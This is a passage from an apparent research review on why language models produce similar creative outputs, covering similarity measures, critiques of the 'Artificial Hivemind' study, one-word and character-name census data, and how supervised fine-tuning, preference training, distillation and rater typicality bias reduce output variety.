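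Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They used two methods to sort answers from 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared. In the first, the AI model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assigned each answer one main idea. In the second, software grouped the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second, compared with 0.11 for answers to different prompts.

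| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by embeddings) | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a word-sampling method meant to increase variety. The share was at least as high with ordinary sampling.

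A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair does not, the pair that shares it scores higher only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Still, answers to the same prompt pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do. If 20 percent of different-idea pairs pass, and every same-idea pair does, then 52 percent of same-prompt pairs must share an idea for 61 percent to pass overall. If 32 percent of different-idea pairs pass, the share is 43 percent. Both shares are minimums, since they would be higher if some same-idea pairs fell short. The estimates are approximate because the figures come from different sets of answers, but they suggest that two answers to the same prompt very often contain the same idea.

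The new reference level could also be too strict. AI models wrote all the answers in it, so if models share a style that people don't, that style also raises the scores of pairs with different ideas. The reference level would then hide some of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues were looking for.

### One river, not two clusters

The best-known illustration in *Artificial Hivemind* is a chart of metaphors about time from 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as saying that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. Drawing such a chart requires reducing each embedding to two dimensions. For the answers that Jiang's team shared, two dimensions preserve only about 18 percent of the variation, so texts that look close together on the chart may be far apart in the original embeddings.

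The critics therefore collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 listed everything each answer compared time to, and did the same for the 2,150 answers from Jiang's team. The columns below add up to more than 100 percent because some answers contain several metaphors.

| Time compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 models from Jiang's team |
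|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Neither set of answers has a second group nearly as large as the one that uses the river. Both sets include many rarer comparisons, but in the newer answers these come mostly from a few models that often list several metaphors for the user to choose from. Such lists make up 132 of the 750 answers, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appear only in them. Of the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85 percent use the river. The effective number of comparisons is 1.86 for those answers and 6.23 for all the answers, while two equal clusters would have an effective number of 2. Jiang and colleagues described the pattern wrongly, but on this prompt the models are at least as repetitive as the paper claimed.

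Time is an extreme case, though. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on 12 topics and had Claude sort 100 answers per topic by main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the answers about time and 72 percent of those about change, but only 23 percent of those about nature.

### Does switching models help?

In the same data, a reader gets more variety by switching models. Over the 12 topics, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' results, while two answers from different models had an average similarity of about 0.65. The critics don't report the second figure, but it follows from their average distances, where distance is one minus similarity. The average distance between any two of the 750 answers on a topic is 0.341. One pair in 15 comes from a single model, and those pairs have an average distance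 of 0.191, so pairs from different models have an average distance of about 0.352.

On this task, asking a different model produced more variety than asking the same one again. Some of the difference may come from format, since an answer with one metaphor looks different from a list of five. The figure is lower than the 0.71 to 0.82 that Jiang and colleagues found, but they used other models and a much wider range of prompts.

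Their count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is also less striking than it appears. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Fully distinct models would produce a count of one, and eight is closer to one than to 22. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

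The lack of a human comparison is the largest gap in the evidence on both sides. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do it constantly might be copying human habits. The critics paid volunteers online to answer three prompts, but left the answers out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### What the revised paper says

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the critique. The main text doesn't mention the critique, but its wording is more careful in the places the critics attacked. The two clusters have become "visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", with the river as the dominant one. The revised text also says that the reference level from different prompts is "not a matched baseline". The critics had quoted a conclusion that models need changes in training, and the new version treats training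 as one part of the remedy. (The critics had shown that rewording the prompt raises measured variety too.)

The similarity scores have held up, since the critics used a mostly different set of models and got nearly the same average within each model. However, the claim that a score above 0.8 shows a shared idea has not held up. The abstract still says that different models produce "strikingly similar outputs", which is fair for time and rivers but much less fair for metaphors about nature.

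### Are models becoming more alike?

Similarity between models matters more if it is increasing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe. The researchers divided the releases into nine periods and measured the distance between answers from different providers' models within each period.

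The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the everyday prompts. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per provider and period, to check that no provider with many models was driving the result. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

The direction of the trend is therefore fairly certain, but its cause is unclear. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the distance between two models also depends on how much each model's answers vary. Suppose one model usually compares time to a river and another usually compares it to a thief, but both sometimes use other comparisons. If each began giving only its usual comparison, their answers would be closer together on average, even though the usual comparisons were as different as before.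 Researchers could distinguish this from providers moving towards the same ideas by collecting several answers to each prompt from each model.

The small fall on everyday prompts, about 5 percent in three years, is more relevant to books because those prompts include real requests for creative writing.

### Longer texts can look more alike

Changes in the length of answers could also produce such a trend. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 long Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The commenters and topics stayed the same, so a good measure of shared ideas should have changed little.

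Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 with the embedding model DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no clear pattern. Unlike DeBERTa, BGE was trained to compare sentences, so choosing a model trained for that purpose isn't enough to prevent scores from rising with text length.

This had misled Liu in an earlier study, which used DeBERTa and appeared to show that conservative Reddit users, but not liberal ones, became more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The replacements didn't preserve the original topic, author or date, yet they reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups, because the amount people wrote had changed.

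A review of 31 studies lists the one by Patel and colleagues among those exposed to the problem, because it compares different periods without adjusting for length. The Alternate Uses Task may be especially vulnerable, since Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into one embedding. If newer models write longer lists, the lists could look more alike even if the ideas are as varied as before. Nobody has yet checked whether this happened.

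Length is less of a concern for the Artificial Hivemind results because they compare models at a single point in time. Liu and Shu's review included 14 studies that made this kind of comparison using embedding models trained for similarity or sold by AI companies, and it rated none of those studies at risk from length.

### Asking for a single word

One-word answers can be compared without embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models from more than 20 developers on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Each model answered every prompt eight times. Two answers counted as the same only if they were the same word, ignoring plurals and variant spellings.

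The models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when asked to pick any word. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees they named, and hammer made up 95 percent of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80 percent of the total. The top answer took 58 percent in the typical category, but the top virtue, honesty, took only 23 percent.

Models that avoid the usual answer mostly choose the same alternative. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91 percent of the time. In an earlier round, 44 models asked for an unusual fruit named durian in 44 percent of answers and rambutan in 34 percent.

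The one-word limit did not cause this. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer from each longer reply, oak was still at 95 percent. The top answer was the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so models are not just repeating the most common word. For example, potatoes come up more often than carrots in ordinary text, but models asked to name a vegetable almost never answer "potato".

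To compare individual models, Parikh scored each answer by −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers. An answer that made up half of them scored 1 bit, and one that made up a quarter scored 2. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers, averaging 1.00 bits. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the least conventional, averaging 5.30 bits, which is the score for an answer that makes up about one in 39 of the other models' answers. Some of Phi-4's unusual answers were mistakes, such as naming a barometer as a kind of weather.

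By these scores, newer models across six major providers tended to give more conventional answers, but the overall trend was weak enough to be chance once Parikh compared models of similar size. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen did become more conventional. Some of Anthropic's latest models became less conventional, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98, so new releases don't necessarily make models more alike.

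The provider's settings also affect a model's score. For 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning turned off. Models that reason before they answer apparently tend to choose the obvious answer.

### Are people more varied?

The census also provides some of the comparison with humans that the Hivemind debate lacks. In an older psychological study, American undergraduates had listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh compared each student's first answer with the models' answers in 20 categories that both studies covered. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, each group's most common answer made up 69 percent of answers for the models and 36 percent for the students. Only 31 percent of the students named oak first when listing trees. Oranges made up 14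 percent of the students' fruit answers but 3 of the models' 828.

Parikh counted eight answers from each model but one from each student, which might distort the comparison. So Parikh also compared them using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

The two groups' tasks differed slightly, since the students knew they would list many items and the models gave only one. The students were also probably more alike than people in general, so a broader group might show an even larger gap. The clearest exception was countries. Students could think first of their home country, which models don't have, and two thirds of them named the United States. The models almost never did, and spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

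Models also give similar answers on tests of creativity. Emily Wenger, who also co-wrote the three-year trend study, and Yoed Kenett compared people and models in "Large language models are homogeneously creative" (2026). According to Parikh, they found that the models' answers were far more similar to one another than people's were. Patel and colleagues cite this among several studies in which models score about as well as people for creativity, or better, but vary much less as a group. In one such study, models had to name words as unrelated to each other as possible, and "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of their lists, though someone who sees only one list may well find it original.

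The evidence that models vary less than people is therefore fairly strong for single words and standard creativity tests. It is harder to say whether the gap is as large for stories, because a writer may well make a common word choice, such as "oak" when a tree is needed, and still write a story unlike anybody else's.

### Elara, Elias and Leo

The same habit shows up in fiction, for example in character names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each based on the same five images or words. They collected 44,782 stories across several experiments, including tests of ways to reduce repetition.

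When the models could name characters as they liked, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3 percent of the time on average, about as often as if the model had picked each name at random from a list of 14. A typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters, and asking it to avoid clichéd names did not help.

The chance of a match differed a good deal between providers. It was 18.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, equivalent to drawing at random from about five names, and 3.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, equivalent to drawing from about 26. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, but the names used especially often varied by model. Google's Gemma 3 often used Tiber, while Mistral's Ministral 3 often used Elias. Each model's similarity to itself was again more obvious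 than its similarity to other models.

These names only partly match the ones that parents choose. Leo is the most common name in both the models' French stories and the French birth records that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used, but 16.6 percent of the characters have it, compared with 0.7 percent of the babies. In the other three languages, none of the models' five most common names is among the five most popular real names. But novelists don't copy birth records when they name characters, so human stories based on the same images would be a better comparison.

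Repeated names also don't prove that the stories are alike. An author can replace Elara with another name in seconds without making the book more original. Plots are harder to change. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites work by Weijia Xu and colleagues, who found that AI stories with different wording still reused many of the same plot elements. Repeated plot elements are likely to matter more than repeated names to readers choosing a second or third AI novel.

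### What a sound measurement would need

Researchers would need to check any score against people's judgments before using it to say that texts share ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest asking people which pairs of answers are alike and testing which automatic score agrees with them best. A cut-off such as 0.8 would then have a known meaning. Having another AI model judge similarity is cheaper but risky, because AI judges prefer text that resembles their own and change their ratings when somebody rewords the question.

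The comparison also needs human answers to the same prompts, and some proof that people wrote them. Van Overschelde and colleagues collected the student word lists that Parikh used in around 2004, long before students could have used chatbots. Older story collections could serve the same purpose if researchers gave models the original writers' instructions. Collecting several answers from each model would show whether the variety comes from within each model or from differences between providers.

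To study trends over time, Liu and Shu recommend comparing only texts of similar length, using several embedding models, and repeating their test with random texts of the same length. If the random texts show the same trend, the ideas probably haven't changed. Researchers also have to choose prompts where variety is desirable. Dhingra points out that users want the same answer every time they ask a factual question but different answers when they ask for ideas.

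Nobody has yet done all this for complete stories, let alone novels. It would also help to use prompts as detailed as the ones people write, since a 100-word description of a scene leaves less for the model to fill in with its usual choices. To learn whether similarity puts readers off, researchers would have to follow individual readers to see whether those who give up on one AI romance also avoid the next.

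## At which stage of training does variety disappear?

The comparison a model uses most often for time could come from the books and web pages it learned to predict, or from the post-training that turned it into an assistant. To find out which, researchers measure how varied the answers are at each stage of training, using models whose developers have published the intermediate versions. The large commercial providers publish only the finished product, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller open models.

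### One prompt, four stages

Given the request "Write a metaphor about time", a base model may compare time to a river, a thief or a rubber band, or it may continue with nine more writing exercises instead of answering.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by lowering a loss of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the example answer. The loss reaches zero only when *P* is 1, so if the examples contain just one metaphor about time, a perfect imitator uses it every time. If they contain 100 such metaphors and 80 involve a river, it uses a river 80 percent of the time.

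Too much SFT can also make a model's output less varied. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares moderate and excessive SFT on mathematics. The average entropy per token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 0.184 with moderate SFT to 0.024 with excessive SFT. Entropy is the exponent in the formula for the effective number of ideas, so if these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a 100-token answer has the variety of about 98 million equally likely texts in the moderate case and 11 in the excessive one. Most of the 98 million would be rewordings of each other. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

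Preference training rewards whichever answer the raters liked better, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best possible result is

*P*(new) ∝ *P*(old) × *e*^(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. DPO aims at the same result. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer the river to the thief. A standard reward model then gives the river a reward 0.2 higher, since ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. If the model used both images equally often before, the river's share rises to 88 percent at β = 10 and 98 percent at β = 20. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, warn about this effect, in which a slight majority among raters becomes a strong preference in the model.

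If raters liked both images equally, the formula would not change their proportions, so a model that already used the river eight times as often as the thief would continue to do so. Preference training can therefore preserve an imbalance from an earlier stage as well as create a new one.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same goal. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's answers fell continuously during such training. When an automatic test replaces the reward model, every correct answer receives the same reward, so the formula does not favour one over another. But the model learns only from answers it produces, so a correct answer that it never produces is not reinforced. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this kind of training reduced the number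 of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where variety would have been most useful.

### An early result from summaries

The first careful comparison of training stages traced the loss of variety to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The 16 summaries shared far more wording and meaning after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

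Their penalty corresponds to β = 20 in the formula above. When they tried a stronger penalty, variety fell further, even though the stronger penalty should have preserved variety by keeping the model closer to its SFT version. The formula describes the result of training that works perfectly, and real training evidently has some other effect as well.

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so their results cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures worked poorly on long answers. Another early study, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated variety in the choice of the next token from variety in whole answers and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

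### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covers 13 versions of Olmo 3, including the base model. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the versions studied all have about 7 billion parameters. Every version answered each prompt 16 times in each of 15 tasks, from school mathematics to short stories. The study measures variety as the average embedding distance between the 16 answers to a prompt.

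The 13 versions are the base model and three lines of descent from it:

- The *two-teacher line* went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
- The *broad-data line* went through the same stages, but its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
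- The *direct line* skipped SFT and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-teacher, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Broad-data, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Direct, all 15 tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
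| Two-teacher, creative writing | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Broad-data, creative writing | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Direct, creative writing | – | – | 0 | 100% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly affect when variety disappears. The two-teacher line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The broad-data line had more variety after SFT, and preference training then removed much of the extra variety. The researchers suggest that preference training has little effect on a model whose answers are already alike, because the preferred and rejected answers barely differ.

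However, the broad-data line started its SFT from the two-teacher model, not the base model. The two-teacher model had already been through its own SFT, and 62 percent of the variety was gone. Further training on broader data restored some of it, leaving 38 percent still missing. The new examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Both lines still ended up with about the same variety.

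For creative writing, the contrast between the lines mostly disappears. Both lost about half their variety during SFT, and preference training removed less than a tenth more. These rows are more relevant to novels than the 15-task averages, which include programming and arithmetic.

The direct line kept its variety in fiction because training had hardly changed its stories. Its rewards were for mathematics, programming and following instructions, or a general mixture, and none was specifically for good stories. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. The 93 percent is therefore not proof that reinforcement learning is harmless. Where the reward did apply, reinforcement learning could narrow answers a great deal. In the broad-data line, it removed variety equal to 37 percent of the base model's on school mathematics.

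### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

The two fully trained models wrote better stories than the base model, according to the judge, which preferred each of them to it more than 97 percent of the time. Over the same training, variety in stories fell by about 63 percent. By a measure similar to the effective number of ideas, 16 stories counted as 6.9 different ones if they came from the base model and 2.6 if they came from either trained model.

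Most of the improvement came at SFT too. After that stage, the judge already preferred the two-teacher model's stories 97 percent of the time and the broad-data model's 93 percent of the time over the base model's. The later stages further reduced variety and raised these rates only slightly, though a model that wins 97 percent of its comparisons has little room to show improvement. Comparisons with a stronger model would better show what the later stages added.

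The wording of the stories became more varied as their content converged. A score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the two-teacher line. Base models often get stuck repeating a sentence, which may explain their low score. Still, a reader could find new phrasing in each of 16 stories that tell much the same story.

Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. An incoherent story raises the variety score because it differs from good ones, but readers lose nothing when it disappears. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues excluded this worthless variety by counting only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop in variety remained. On one programming test, less than 10 percent remained, because most of the base model's variety came from wrong answers. Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect ones, so it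 is unknown how much of the 63 percent readers would miss.

Switching off the two-teacher model's written reasoning did not restore variety on most tasks, though in stories it recovered about 13 percent of what training had removed. This partial recovery fits Parikh's finding that models give less conventional one-word answers without reasoning, but its small size suggests that most of the narrowing is in the trained model itself.

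### Was the river there all along?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals preferences that base models already have. They first gave the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* to successive versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family. After SFT, a model's answers to the same prompt already had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.81. Largely the same prompts produced the most repetitive answers from one stage to the next.

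Both versions of Tülu 3 lost about a third of the variety left after SFT during preference training. In the smaller version, similarity rose from 0.706 to 0.802, so the average distance between answers fell from 0.294 to 0.198. Fortier and colleagues describe the increases in similarity after SFT as modest, which understates the change in Tülu 3. The two Olmo 3 models lost only 13 to 15 percent, so the size of the later loss depends on the training recipe.

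To find out what SFT contributes, the team trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]", but none was about the five test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, although no training example contained these images.

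The next experiment added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. The last version used food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and doubt as a piece of old sushi. The model did not learn to use these images at all, even though training went through the examples 14 times.

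The model did learn to compare time to a sandwich when the roughly 1,000 examples included five to seven copies of the metaphor. Fortier and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results show that SFT strengthens a familiar image more easily than it introduces an unlikely one.

The failed food metaphors also suggest that an odd example can make a model use its favourite metaphor less often, even if the odd one doesn't catch on. In a repeat of the experiment that adjusted all of the model's internal numbers instead of a small added set, the single sandwich example lowered the river's share from 57 to 39 percent, and the cupcake lowered the photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors from 79 to 32 percent. Neither food appeared in the answers. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the change may be chance.

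Finally, Fortier and colleagues tested three base models without training them further. When the prompt began a metaphor about time, the models produced a wide range of images. When it opened with a cheerful offer of help, as a chatbot might, the range narrowed sharply. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of theirs. Well-known metaphors in the prompt also narrowed the range. In a test with Llama 3.1, less conventional ones reduced the river's share to 27 percent and brought out 26 other images.

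### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies find that much of the narrowing is already present after SFT, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the training data and recommend using examples from more sources. But Fortier and colleagues suspect that more varied examples would not help much, because the preferences come from the base model.

Their apparent disagreement about base models is easier to resolve. A base model's answers can be varied because they imitate many kinds of writer. Suppose the training text came from ten equally common kinds of writer, each with a different favourite image for time that they use 90 percent of the time. If the prompt doesn't indicate which kind is writing, the model uses each image in about 9 percent of its answers. If SFT then trains it to write as one of them, that writer's image rises to 90 percent. The habit was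 already in the base model, as Fortier and colleagues argue, but SFT determined which writer's habit became dominant.

Their own results fit this account. For three of the five topics, the most common image changed between the chatbot-style prompt and their trained version of Llama 3.1. For language, it went from a bridge to a map, and for hope, from a light to a compass. SFT seems to have selected among several habits instead of uncovering a single one. Anthropic's Claude wrote the metaphors used in training, so training on them may have taught the model more than a format.

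Dierking and colleagues found that post-training can override a base model's leanings. They trained models on everyday dilemmas in which one answer reflected, for example, individualism and the other collectivism, and the training always favoured the same side. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when they had previously leaned the other way. Preference training and reinforcement learning also shifted models towards the favoured side. The effect carried over to topics left out of the training and to answers in the models' own words. Choosing between two fixed options is much simpler than writing a novel, and the data were deliberately one-sided, but the experiment shows that post-training can do more than reveal what was already dominant.

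The models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, the model also could not recognise which answer matched the requested view, and few looked like refusals. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly leaving the new default in place. In fiction, a dull default does little harm if readers can ask for something else, but a more detailed request will help less if training has also damaged the model's grasp of the alternatives.

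The dispute over data remains open. Karouzos and colleagues' broader examples brought variety back on average, which is hard to explain if data do not matter. But both lines finished at the same level, as one would expect if the limit came from the base model or the later stages they shared. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one on examples from a single source and the other on the same number of examples from twenty sources. It would also have the base model write stories that begin with a chatbot-style opening. If those stories were as alike as the trained model's, Fortier and colleagues' account would hold for more than metaphors.

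### From small models to commercial ones

The percentages lost at each stage don't carry over to the leading commercial models, because those models are much larger than Olmo 3 7B and outsiders cannot inspect their earlier versions. The percentages already differ between Olmo and Tülu, which use broadly similar stages, and commercial providers don't disclose enough about their data to predict the losses in their models.

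The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Fortier and colleagues found it in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the larger version in each family was slightly more repetitive after SFT. Dierking and colleagues included a commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, which became one-sided under SFT just as the open models did. OpenAI had already post-trained this small, older model before the experiment, so the result shows that narrow data can make a commercial model one-sided, but it doesn't show what effect OpenAI's own training had.

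The finished products are at least as narrow as we would expect from this research. The models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also mostly compared time to a river. But providers differ widely in how often their models reuse a character's name, which suggests that their choices still affect how narrow a model becomes.

### Learning from a rival's answers

SFT can also make different companies' models resemble each other. Writing millions of example answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have an existing model write them. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. A student that imitates its teacher well also picks up the teacher's habits, including ones the developers didn't intend to pass on.

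Suppose a teacher model compares time to a river in 80 percent of its answers and to a thief in 10 percent. If two companies train their models on its answers, both models will use the same one of these images about 65 percent of the time. If one company instead uses a teacher with those percentages reversed, the figure drops to 16 percent. The overlap can occur even if the companies never communicate and each believes it has built an independent product.

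Some developers document the practice. The two-teacher version of Olmo 3 learned from Chinese models, and the broad-data version learned partly from OpenAI's. Dream-7B, an open model that refines a whole text in steps instead of writing word by word, was trained on instruction data that includes answers from both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026). The same study tested twelve models that other groups had developed from two of DeepSeek-R1's students and found traces of R1 in all of them, so a teacher's influence can survive further training by people who never used the teacher directly.

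A company can also use a rival's model to rate training answers. The preference training of Olmo 3's broad-data line included pairs of answers that a GPT model had rated. Training on such ratings passes on the rating model's preferences even when that model writes none of the answers.

When developers don't disclose which "teacher" model's answers they trained on, researchers have to infer it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts a possible teacher's answers, then subtracts how well an earlier version of the same model predicted them, because some text is easy for any model to predict. For example, if a model's average loss fell from 0.8 to 0.6 on Llama's answers between versions, and from 1.2 to 0.7 on DeepSeek's, DeepSeek would be the likelier teacher. The newer version still predicts Llama's answers better,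 but it has improved more on DeepSeek's.

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 models that they had trained on answers from known teachers, and it identified the right teacher every time. Using only the newer version's loss usually identified the wrong teacher. The method is less conclusive for models outside such controlled tests, because the real teacher may be missing from the list of candidates or may have learned from another candidate.

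This evidence shows that open models share ancestry much better than it explains why the leading commercial models are alike. Rawat and colleagues note that legal constraints limit distillation between American companies, although major providers have repeatedly reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. Their controlled tests also relied heavily on mathematics problems. Nobody has yet compared a student model's stories with its teacher's before and after distillation, which would show how much closer the student's fiction moves to the teacher's.

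One provider's models can also pick up the habits of another's without distillation, because base models learn from a web that now contains a lot of chatbot text. Qwen3 settled on recurring images with less prompting than the other base models, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this may be because its training data contained more assistant-style examples. If so, some of the convergence they found in base models may have started in the post-training of earlier models.

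Having several teachers may not help much if the teachers are related. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 taught Olmo 3's two-teacher line. When Rawat and colleagues looked for QwQ-32B's most likely teacher, the best match was DeepSeek-R1.

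## Whose taste does training reward?

When post-training narrows the range of stories a model writes, somebody's taste helps decide which kinds survive. The model's initial habits come from the people who wrote its training text, and raters then choose between its answers. Because people are too slow and expensive to score millions of answers, reward models and judge models (language models that grade or compare texts) often replace them. The company training the model writes rules on style and content and chooses the training text, the raters and the models that replace them.

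Training text can have unplanned effects. As Mozo Quesada and colleagues report, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The developers presumably wanted examples of fiction and had no preference for that name or setting.

### Why raters reward the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate answers favour text that feels familiar, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. The argument is based on older findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better.

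If raters have this bias, preference training no longer leaves two equally good answers in their old proportions, because the more common one gets a small bonus just for being common. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

reward = merit + α ln *P*(old),

where *P*(old) is the probability of the answer under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. A random term that is the same for all answers to a prompt makes no difference to the result. The reward then goes into the earlier formula for preference training. Zhang and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, which is 1 divided by the earlier β, so their version is

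*P*(new) ∝ *P*(old) × *e*^(reward/β).

Since *e*^(α ln *P*(old)/β) is the same as *P*(old)^(α/β), substituting the reward gives

*P*(new) ∝ *P*(old)^(1 + α/β) × *e*^(merit/β).

Among answers of equal merit, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Their new probabilities are therefore proportional to their old ones raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

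Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50 percent of its answers, a thief in 30 percent and a weaver in 20 percent, and all three are equally good. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the three probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by that total gives about 78 percent for the river, 17 percent for the thief and 5 percent for the weaver. The effective number of ideas drops from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no rater thought the river was a better image.

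The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether raters really have the bias. *Verbalized Sampling* tests this with HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and measures how typical each answer is by its probability under two large base models. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other won the higher helpfulness rating about 59 percent of the time.

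The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. These numbers can't go directly into the exponent, because they apply to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. We can still work out the size of the effect using Kirk and colleagues' penalty for summaries, which corresponds to a β of 0.05 here. With an α of 0.57, that penalty would roughly triple an answer's odds against an equally good rival if its tokens were typically 10 percent more probable than the rival's.

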